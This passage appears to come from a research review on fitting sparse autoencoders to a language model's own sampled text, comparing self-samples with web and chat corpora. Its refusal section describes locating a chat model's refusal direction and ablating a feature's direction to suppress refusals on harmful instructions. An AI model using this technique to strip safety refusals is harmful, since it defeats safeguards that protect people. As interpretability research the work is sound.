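| Model | Tokens sampled (millions) | Vocabulary seen anywhere | Vocabulary seen as first token | First-token KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 111 | 99.8% | 21.5% | 0.26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 100 | 99.3% | 5.4% | 1.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 103 | 99.0% | 3.1% | 1.12 |
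| Pythia 6.9B | 58 | 99.4% | 13.4% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2B | 121 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 110 | 95.8% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 110 | 96.1% | 9.2% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 180 | 98.0% | 10.3% | 0.11 |

Covering 93% or more of the vocabulary is a weak test, because a token counts even if it appears only once. In a sample of 100 million tokens, each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary appears 2,000 times on average. The first-token figures are less alarming than they look, because many tokens are word endings or fragments that would rarely open a real document either. Cho and colleagues give no first-token figures for a real corpus.

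The KL column compares the first tokens in the samples with the model's own prediction after BOS. The comparison uses no training text, so even a value of zero wouldn't show that Q resembles P. Cho and colleagues attribute the missing openings to limited sampling. That may be only part of the explanation, since Pythia 6.9B has the best match of the three Pythia models despite having the fewest tokens. All three trained on the Pile, so differences in P can't explain the spread among them.

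Williams and colleagues compared samples with real text. Each calibration set contained 128 examples of 2,048 tokens, and they averaged results over five sets. C4 is filtered web text, WikiText comes from Wikipedia's better articles, and Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by another model, Mixtral.

| Model and text | Perplexity | Repetition | Vocabulary coverage | N-gram diversity | Zipf coefficient |
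|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B: C4 | 19.30 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 2B: WikiText | 14.93 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 2B: Cosmopedia | 6.49 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 2B: own samples | 7.22 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: C4 | 8.65 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: WikiText | 6.75 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: Cosmopedia | 3.37 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
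| Llama 3.1 8B: own samples | 6.29 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 1.24 |

Repetition is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same example. It barely differs between the samples and real text, because ordinary writing also reuses "the" and commas constantly. N-gram diversity is the share of one- to four-token sequences that are distinct, and both models' samples score lowest on it. They also use less of the vocabulary. Gemma's samples contain roughly 18,000 different tokens, compared with 26,000 in the same amount of C4.

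The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply frequency falls from the most common token to the rarest. Taken at face value, a coefficient of 1.16 makes the 10,000th most common token about 44,000 times rarer than the most common one, while a coefficient of 1.25 makes it 100,000 times rarer.

The samples are slightly but consistently less varied than two English corpora, neither of which is P. Both models in the table also had to start with an English word, so the figures don't describe what they would write without that constraint.

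### Why low perplexity is not evidence of a match

A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average loss per token. Gemma's perplexity on its own samples was 7.22, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Its perplexity on C4 was more than twice as high, which might suggest that its own samples are closer to what it learned.

But the average loss on a model's own samples estimates $H(Q)$, the entropy of the samples, which doesn't depend on P. A model that wrote one memorised sentence over and over would score a perfect 1. Mixtral's text in Cosmopedia was far more predictable to Llama than Llama's own text, although it is hardly more representative of Llama's training data.

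Low perplexity can even accompany worse text. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) studied ELF, a diffusion language model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing token by token. When they increased the refinement steps from 16 to 64, the text's perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 44.5 to 19.0, but repetition of four-token sequences rose twelvefold.

A difference in prompting may explain why the perplexities in the table are low even though Cao and colleagues found base models' samples less predictable than real text. Cao and colleagues had models continue real documents, which largely fixed the subject, whereas Williams and colleagues let the model choose it. Williams and colleagues' models may have written about easier subjects, or in more formulaic prose, than the average C4 page, and still have diverged from what a human would have written.

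### Samples from post-trained models

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 samples from 16 post-trained models. Each sample continued one of 36 short openings with no set topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", rather than starting from the BOS token alone. They sampled without a chat template, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

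The topics differed clearly between model families. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of the text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, compared with 23% for Qwen and 20% for DeepSeek. Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%). Religion accounted for 4.6% of DeepSeek's samples and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen produced a distinctive cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier could identify the family from a single sample 80% of the time, but the exact model only half the time.

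Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen may have trained on many exam questions, but none of the comparisons includes any training data. The openings also influence the subjects, so these figures may not even roughly reflect what is in the training data. Expository openings such as "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more mathematics and programming.

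The samples also don't show what a model can do. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's samples concerned law, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other families on legal benchmarks. A tool fitted on those samples would have very little data on what the model computes when it processes a contract.

Chat templates narrow the output further. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, meaning that a few typical answers take up most of the probability.

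G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar narrowing at the level of single tokens. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies, meaning the next token was nearly certain, compared with 1.74 nats on web pages from C4. Part of that gap comes from comparing chat with web pages, so they also had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on every set of answers. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in the base version of Llama and in models of about 2 billion parameters.

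This matters for calibration data because the activations differ as well. G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama's activations that track how surprising the last token was and how uncertain the next one is. The directions they found when the model read its own replies were nearly unrelated to those they found when it read another model's replies in the same chat format. On-policy text (responses the studied model wrote itself) may therefore be a poor guide to how a post-trained model represents text written by others.

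Reinforcement learning also affects the samples. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on a public set of questions. Given only the start of its chat template, the model very consistently wrote a question, worked through it and gave a final answer. Bansal and Sanghavi found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, often wrote "Wait", the word it uses to begin a correction, when given only the BOS token.

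Samples can include kinds of text that the training data lacks. Open-Reasoner-Zero's dataset contained questions and answers but no reasoning, because the model generated the reasoning itself during training. The model now writes mostly reasoning, which even full access to that dataset wouldn't provide.

### Biases and their causes

Rare text is the most likely to be missing from what a model writes. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling (2022)* tested this with artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. The trained models underestimated the probability of genuine sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of rare, ill-formed sequences. Sampling settings can make the loss much worse. Uncommon words make up about 11% of human text, and Yang and Pan found that GPT-2 used them at between zero and 1.27 times that rate, depending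 only on the rule for choosing tokens. A researcher can therefore match the human rate of rare words, but the words may still appear in the wrong combinations.

A phrase that has just appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time, so a model can get stuck repeating it. In Kwon and Zou's study, 6.8% of samples fell into a loop, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and over 96% of the loops continued to the length limit. Qwen's loops began about 6,300 characters in, on average. At four characters per token, about 60% of a 4,096-token sample would then be loop, so loops would make up at least 6% of Qwen's tokens. That much repetition in an SAE's calibration data strongly pushes the SAE to use features on a handful of phrases. Kwon and Zou cut each looping sample at the point where the loop began, which is an easy fix.

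Every sample starts at the beginning of a document, so short samples contain many introductions and few reference lists. The first few tokens also determine much of what follows, so choosing them from an English word list or sampling them at a high temperature affects the subject of the whole text.

The evidence on drift in long texts is mixed. Cao and colleagues measured a rise in entropy, but G. and Lindsey found that entropy stayed roughly flat for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at higher ones. The rise is better supported, because Cao and colleagues used 5,000 continuations per setting, while G. and Lindsey used only 20 per temperature. Cao and colleagues speculate that newer models improve faster with size because they finish pretraining on cleaner, less diverse text. This would also skew the models' samples towards that text.

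The mix of languages should follow the mix in the training data, but neither Cho and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues measured it. Forcing samples to open in English hides the mix. Without forced openings, a language could still be over-represented because its documents are easy to start or because it dominated the last stage of training. Chinese text appeared in 9% of Qwen's looping samples and in no more than 1.5% of any other family's.

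Text sampled from a model can contain invented facts, because sampling picks plausible tokens without checking whether the result is true. Williams and colleagues print a Llama sample that summarises a dated NBC News article by a named journalist, and the model could have written it whether or not the article exists. This may matter little for an SAE, since false sentences use much the same grammar and vocabulary as true ones. But invented facts could ruin a probe for truthfulness if the researcher labelled unverified samples as true.

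Some samples contain text the model memorised during training. Kwon and Zou found that many of the social media links in their samples were invalid or invented, but one Llama sample contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some of the questions Open-Reasoner-Zero generated matched its training set word for word. Memorised passages are real training text, but the samples over-represent them, and publishing the samples may expose personal data.

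### One round of sampling and model collapse

These biases resemble the symptoms of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when developers train each new model on the previous one's output. Suppose that each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training corpus, and that each new corpus is a random sample, of the same size, from the previous model. An item that occurs once in the original corpus has about a 63% chance of appearing in the next one and, because a lost item cannot return, about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds.

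When researchers calibrate a tool on a model's own samples, they fit the tool without changing the model's weights. An item missing from one batch can therefore still appear in the next, and losses don't accumulate from batch to batch. The samples will still lack anything the model never learned.

Even training a model on its own samples does not necessarily damage it if the training happens once and includes other data. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems, which lowered its average score on older tasks from 29.5 to 23.6. When they mixed in BOS-only samples, the score fell only to 28.2, compared with 24.7 when they mixed in real pretraining text. The samples are better suited to this use than to interpretability, because the aim was to keep the new model close to the old one, and Q is by definition the right distribution for that.

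The effect of generated text also depends on its role in training. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining (2026)* compared generated text with random tokens in the same positions. Generated text did less damage than random tokens when the model only had to predict it, and more when it served only as context for predicting other text.

Compression could bring back the compounding losses because it changes the weights. If an engineer prunes a model using its own text, then samples from the pruned model and uses those samples to prune it again, the second set of samples carries over the errors of the first.

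## How much the choice of text changes a feature dictionary

A model's own samples tend to be less varied than ordinary text and to contain less rare material. How much this harms an SAE depends on how much its features change with the text used to fit it. Researchers have measured this by fitting SAEs for the same model on different real corpora.

### Finding refusal in a chat model

Chat models refuse some requests, and a single direction in their activations has a large influence on whether they do. Researchers find this refusal direction by averaging the activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

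$$r = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmless}}]$$

A good SAE should be able to build $r$ from a few features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, note that SAEs fitted on chats have captured refusal while SAEs fitted on pretraining text have missed it. The evidence comes from an experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small assistant from Alibaba. The experimenters fitted one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and various chatbots. Both had 32,768 features, used 400 million tokens and were fitted to the same middle layer. They also put the Pile passages into Qwen's chat template, as if each were a user's request.

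| SAE fitted on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

On either corpus, the SAE fitted on the other one explained six or seven percentage points less of the variation in the activations, and used more features to do it. That is a modest difference, but the difference on refusal was much larger. When an SAE reconstructs both sets of activations, its constant term cancels in the subtraction, leaving

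$$\hat r = W_{dec}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(h_{\text{harmful}})] - \mathbb{E}[f(h_{\text{harmless}})]\right)$$

Each feature therefore contributes in proportion to how much more active it is on harmful instructions. The experimenters took the features with the largest differences, refitted their weights and measured how much of $r$ was still missing. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to recover more of $r$ than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

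The chat SAE's top features were also easier to understand. Two were active on the template's special tokens after harmful requests, and one was active on those tokens after harmless requests. The Pile SAE's top features included one active at the ends of an assistant's answers and one active on line breaks, often in chemistry text. The single Pile SAE feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb".

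The experimenters then removed one feature's direction $d$ from the model's activations at every layer and token, replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. They tried this on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's most refusal-like feature suppressed refusals better than removing the Pile SAE's, and slightly better than removing $r$ itself. They checked some of the answers for coherence but did not measure whether the change damaged the model in other ways.

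Their explanation is that harmful requests are much rarer in the Pile than other mentions of harm, so a dictionary of limited size is unlikely to include a feature for them. A larger dictionary might have included one.

The text mattered more than which version of the model processed it. An SAE fitted on the base model's activations on chats captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one fitted on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Similarly, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that when both models' SAEs are fitted on the Pile, each works surprisingly well on the other model, except on tokens with unusually large activations, such as BOS. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* finds that transfer depends on the model and on the fine-tuning.

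Neither corpus in the refusal experiment was Qwen's training text, which is unpublished, and other models wrote the chat replies. The chat data helped because it resembled D, the text the SAE would be used on. An SAE fitted only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did. So, at least for refusal, a good collection of real requests may be more useful than replies in the model's own words. Samples the model generates from the BOS token alone could miss refusal for the same reason the Pile did.

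### Specialised text and whole conversations

O'Neill and colleagues found a similar benefit in medicine. They fitted SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google fitted on broad text. At the same dictionary sizes, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance on medical text.

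They also examined the part of each activation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. If a linear function of the activation can predict this error, the SAE has missed structure it could in principle have represented. Gemma Scope left more of this predictable error than the medical SAEs did, which fits the idea that a broad dictionary uses its features for common patterns. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, whereas Gemma Scope's features on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

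The size of the gain may not carry over to other medical text. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples in the same format. Some of the gain may come from fitting exam questions rather than medical content.

The company Goodfire tried several corpora in 2024 while building a tool for steering Llama 3 8B Instruct. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the most effective features for chat, while features from the web corpus FineWeb transferred less well. Goodfire suspects that many features that control a chat model's behaviour are active on the chat template's special tokens, which web text lacks. Mixing chats with web text and instructions produced more varied features, but far more of them were dead or almost never active. With a fixed amount of data,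 adding subjects leaves less text for each. These were partly qualitative impressions, but they suggest that making calibration data more diverse can make the features worse unless there is also more data.

How researchers split the text can matter as much as where it comes from. They usually join documents and split the result into equal-length blocks, so a block can begin halfway through one conversation and end in an unrelated one. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits base models, which see such blocks in pretraining, but not assistants trained on complete conversations. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, GPT-4o rated 7.0% of features as high quality when the SAE was fitted on blocks of the Pile, 10.2% on blocks of instruction data and 21.1% on whole conversations. Changing the corpus added about 3 percentage points, and keeping conversations intact added about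 11 more. Self-sampling can introduce the same problem when samples are joined, as Williams and colleagues did to fill each example.

A researcher who already has a general SAE can add a domain without starting again. One experiment started with a Gemma 2B SAE fitted on web text and used 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject. Training the general SAE further on the textbooks improved its reconstructions but barely changed its features. A small second SAE, fitted only on what the general one failed to reconstruct, did slightly worse on reconstruction but found rarer and more novel features. In a blind comparison, raters judged those features more specific to the subject than those of a small SAE fitted directly on the textbooks. The same method could combine a general SAE fitted on a model's samples with a small one fitted on text from D.

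Even with better text, an SAE may not be the best tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompts.

### Features that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs can differ even when the model and the text are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and comparing the resulting dictionaries.

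The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, using an algorithm that maximises the average similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for the encoder directions $e$, which detect features, and the decoder directions $d$, which rebuild the activation. Feature $i$ counts as shared if both pairings match it to the same feature $j$ and

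$$\cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The shared feature ratio is the fraction of features that pass this test.

SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. A pair with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42%, even though both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

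To interpret how many features SAEs fitted on two different corpora share, we need to know how many are shared by SAEs fitted on the same corpus with different random seeds. Suppose an SAE fitted on a model's samples shares 30% of its features with one fitted on the training text. If two SAEs fitted on the training text with different seeds also share only 30%, there is no sign that changing the text made a difference. If they share 90%, changing the text altered most of the dictionary.

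That baseline varies with the type of SAE, so a baseline from one kind can't be used for another. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, were less stable than an older type that penalises total feature activity. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller SAEs of the older type had found more than 90% of features in common.

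Using the same seed for every SAE can make their dictionaries look more alike than they would with different seeds, so it doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to the close matches another team found between features in neighbouring layers.

The instability may be less serious than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Each unstable feature had little effect, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds may divide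 that region differently. A researcher comparing corpora could therefore use several seeds for each corpus and give most weight to the features that recur.

Training methods can also raise the baseline. *Aligned Training* (2026) made features significantly more consistent across seeds by forcing each feature's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of 1. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses six statistics about each feature to predict which features are unstable. Its classifier can be fitted on one model and applied to larger models or models from another family.

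The refusal experiment used only one seed for each combination of model and text, so it has no baseline for variation between seeds. Still, a lucky seed probably doesn't explain its main result. The SAEs were of the older, more stable type, and all three SAEs fitted on chat data captured the refusal direction better than the one fitted on the chat model's Pile activations. The refusal direction is also a fixed target, so the comparison doesn't depend on pairing up features between SAEs.

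### How much data a dictionary needs

The amount of calibration data also changes the features, even when the type of text stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. It compares SAEs fitted on each model's activations from 500 million tokens of FineWeb with SAEs fitted on 1%, 5% or 10% of those activations (5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens).

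Reconstruction needed little data. The SAEs fitted on 25 million and 50 million tokens usually preserved the model's predictions about as well as the 500-million-token version, and even 5 million tokens left only a modest gap. The individual features took much longer to settle, as the results for Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE type | Tokens (millions) | Same counterpart in both pairings | Shared features |
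|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

ReLU is the older type of SAE, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features rather than the number for each token. The third column counts features whose encoder and decoder pairings give the same counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE. The last column counts only those for which both cosines are at least 0.7. At 5 million tokens, two-thirds of the BatchTopK features had such a counterpart, but only about one in 45 closely matched it.

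Even these figures may overstate the overlap. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights, which tends to increase overlap.

The results suggest that a small sample may be enough for a self-sampled SAE used mainly for reconstruction, which helps because generating text is slow. To attribute mismatched features to the choice of text, however, both SAEs have to be fitted on the same number of tokens. If one is fitted on 50 million sampled tokens and the other on 500 million tokens of real text, most of the BatchTopK features could fail to match because of the difference in quantity alone.

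Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a carefully chosen subset of activations could do better than a random one. They repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already selected, which gave a more diverse but distorted set. At 5 million tokens, the average length of the chosen vectors was 29% above that of the full stream, whereas random selection left the average unchanged.

Random selection preserved reconstruction better, but diverse selection scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons. In that test, a language model describes a feature from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. An SAE fitted on a distorted sample can therefore have features that are easier to describe but reconstruct the model's activations less accurately overall. High interpretability scores for an SAE fitted on self-sampled text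 would not show that the samples were representative.

### When two dictionaries should agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when an SAE fitted on part of the data should recover the same features as one fitted on all of it. Let $W_{1,N}$ hold the decoder directions, scaled to equal length, of an SAE fitted on $N$ activations, and let $W_{q,N}$ hold those of an SAE fitted on a random fraction $q$ of them. Then, for any fixed $q$ above zero,

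$$\min_{\Pi} \left\lVert W_{q,N} - W_{1,N}\,\Pi \right\rVert_F \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

where $\Pi$ reorders the features and the double bars measure the total difference between the two sets of directions. The convergence is in probability, and the same holds for the encoder. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Common population objective:** both runs use the same type of SAE, preprocessing, sparsity method and loss, and give the same weight to each part of the distribution of activations.
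- **Statistical consistency:** as the data grow, the average loss in each run approaches its true value for every setting of the SAE.
- **Optimisation consistency:** training gets close to the best dictionary for the data.
- **Identifiability:** every best dictionary contains the same features, apart from their order, and no different dictionary comes arbitrarily close to being as good.

Self-sampling breaks the first condition. Write $\ell(\theta; x)$ for the loss of an SAE with settings $\theta$ on the activation that the model computes in context $x$. The objectives for samples and training text differ by

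$$R_Q(\theta) - R_P(\theta) = \sum_x \left[Q(x) - P(x)\right]\,\ell(\theta; x)$$

The number of activations, $N$, does not appear in this expression, so more data cannot close the gap. Using a public web corpus or picking activations for diversity breaks the condition in the same way.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the features can still be the same when a condition fails. Two objectives can have the same solution, as they did in the earlier example where the curve passed through all three points. For an SAE with too few features to represent everything, the solutions would match only by coincidence.

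The theorem's other conditions are doubtful even with the real training text. Paulo and Belrose attribute the effect of the seed to the SAE loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. If they are right, ordinary training doesn't meet the optimisation condition. The theorem is most useful for separating the possible causes of a mismatch: too little data, a poor optimum, several equally good dictionaries, or text from the wrong distribution. Only the last is specific to self-sampling and other substitutes for P.

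### Good scores on untrained models

Comparing quality scores instead of features avoids the pairing problem, but some of those scores depend on the text as much as on the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. They trained each SAE in the main experiments on 100 million tokens from the RedPajama corpus.

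Although the random copies had learned nothing about language, in many settings their SAEs scored about as well as the trained models' SAEs on reconstruction and automated interpretability, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed the link between the text and the activations.

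Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, because most words and subjects are absent from any given passage, and that a random network preserves or amplifies it. An SAE can recover that structure and produce features that are easy to describe but reflect nothing the model learned. However, features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that these average scores are not enough to show that SAEs learn anything from trained models, but they don't rule it out.

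Changing the corpus changes both the structure of the text and what the model does with it, so in any comparison, one corpus may produce better scores just because its text is simpler. Self-sampled text is likely to have this advantage because it uses fewer distinct tokens and phrases than web text, which could make its activations easier to reconstruct and its features easier to describe.

To check whether a gain comes from the text, a researcher can run both corpora through the real model and through a copy with random weights, then fit an SAE to each of the four sets of activations. If the samples improve the interpretability score by 0.05 on both the real model and the random copy, the gain probably comes from the text. This check doesn't require the model's training data, so it works for closed-data models. It is unsuitable for scores based on the model's next-token loss, because a random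 model's predictions are useless.

### One neuron with several meanings

Even after an SAE's features are fixed, the choice of text can change what researchers think those features mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using individual neurons from the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four corpora.

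One neuron seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from Quora. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with dates, while those from novels described characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher using only one of these corpora would have had good evidence for a label that was incomplete.

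Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron among those they examined. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activations, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a direction had a special role.

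This is partly because each corpus covers only a narrow region of the model's activation space. A simple classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. Sentences with similar meanings also cluster together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a theme, even if the direction doesn't represent that theme in general. A small minority of directions did track the same words across all four corpora.

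The experiment used whole-sentence activations from one old model, and SAE features may be less prone to the illusion than arbitrary directions. Still, a researcher who uses a model's samples both to fit a dictionary and to label its features runs the same risk. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets. When a model's training data is undisclosed, these could include the model's samples, a public web corpus and text from D.

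## Feature dictionaries trained on the model's own text

The experiments on refusal, medicine and chat compared one existing corpus with another. Cho and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between existing text and a model's own samples. They called their method FaithfulSAE and presented it at a student research workshop in July 2025.

They started from two problems. SAEs fitted with different random seeds learn different features, and SAEs fitted on untrained models can score well. They suspected that both problems come from fitting SAEs on text the model can't handle, either because its pretraining data contained nothing similar or because the text is too complex. They argue that an SAE fitted on such text learns "fake features" that misrepresent the model. Using the model's own samples should avoid this, because the model can produce everything in them.

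Avoiding fake features would do nothing about missing ones, and limiting the text to what the model readily writes could make those omissions worse.

### The FaithfulSAE experiment

Cho and colleagues sampled text from seven base models (GPT-2 Small, two sizes of Pythia, Gemma 2B and three sizes of Llama) by prompting each with only the BOS token. They fitted TopK SAEs to the activations from one layer of each model, usually about three-quarters of the way through. The dictionaries had between 12,288 and 18,432 features, with 48 to 80 active on each token. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they used the same amount of text from every source, so differences in quantity can't explain the results.

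Cho and colleagues fitted each SAE twice, with different random seeds, and compared the models' own samples with two kinds of existing text. For the Pythia models, they used FLAN, Open-Instruct and Alpaca, which are collections of instructions with answers. They treated this text as unfamiliar to Pythia because it has had no instruction tuning. For the other five models, they used two web corpora, the Pile and FineWeb. Some tests also include Pythia SAEs fitted on these web corpora.

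### Stability across seeds

Their main score was the shared feature ratio between two SAEs that differ only in the seed. They used Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 but applied it only to the decoder directions, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

On Pythia, the model's own samples gave the most stable features:

| Text used to fit the SAE | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
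| Own samples | 0.715 | 0.291 |
| Samples from the other Pythia model | 0.689 | 0.229 |
| Alpaca | 0.714 | 0.223 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.713 | 0.221 |
| FLAN | 0.611 | 0.128 |

The advantage is clear for the larger model, but for Pythia 1.4B the gap between the model's own samples and Alpaca is only about 10 features out of 14,336. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so how much it would change with another pair of seeds is unknown.

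The samples from the sibling model poorly fit Cho and colleagues' explanation that the differences come from how unfamiliar the text is. Both Pythia models trained on the Pile, so each one's samples should be far more familiar to the other than instruction datasets are. Yet Pythia 1.4B's features were less stable on its sibling's samples than on Alpaca or Open-Instruct, and Pythia 2.8B's were only slightly more stable. Something else about the text, such as its variety or format, probably matters too. FLAN, for example, consists largely of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, so it is unusual in other ways besides being new to Pythia.

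Web text usually did better than the model's own samples:

| Model | Own samples | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.552 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.094 |

Cho and colleagues write that, for every model, dictionaries trained on the model's own samples were less stable than those trained on either web corpus. Their figures show one exception, GPT-2, where the model's own samples beat FineWeb by about 60 features out of 12,288. The Pile beat the model's own samples for all five models, though only slightly for Gemma.

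They suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know, but that the text they sampled from the models was too uniform, especially in its openings. They propose generating more text, raising the temperature or drawing the first token from a flatter distribution. The last two changes would make the samples less like what the model normally writes, which weakens the original argument for using the model's own text.

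The results vary far more between models than between texts. Cho and colleagues lowered the learning rate for larger models, from 0.0002 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.00006 for Llama 3.1 8B, without increasing the amount of text to match. Since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training, the larger models' SAEs may have been less fully trained. If so, the ranking of the texts could change with more training.

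Even a reliable shared feature ratio would measure reproducibility across seeds, not faithfulness to the model. If a corpus repeats a template thousands of times, every seed may learn a feature for it, which would raise the ratio. Cho and colleagues also didn't match features between an SAE fitted on samples and one fitted on web text, so their results don't show whether the two kinds of text produce the same dictionary.

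### Features that are active on random tokens

To count fake features, Cho and colleagues ran a million random tokens through each model. They called a feature fake if it was active on more than 10% of them. They report the results as percentages of the dictionary, which are easier to judge as average numbers of features per SAE:

| Model | Own samples | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 14 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
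| Pythia 1.4B | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67 |
| Gemma 2B | 100 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
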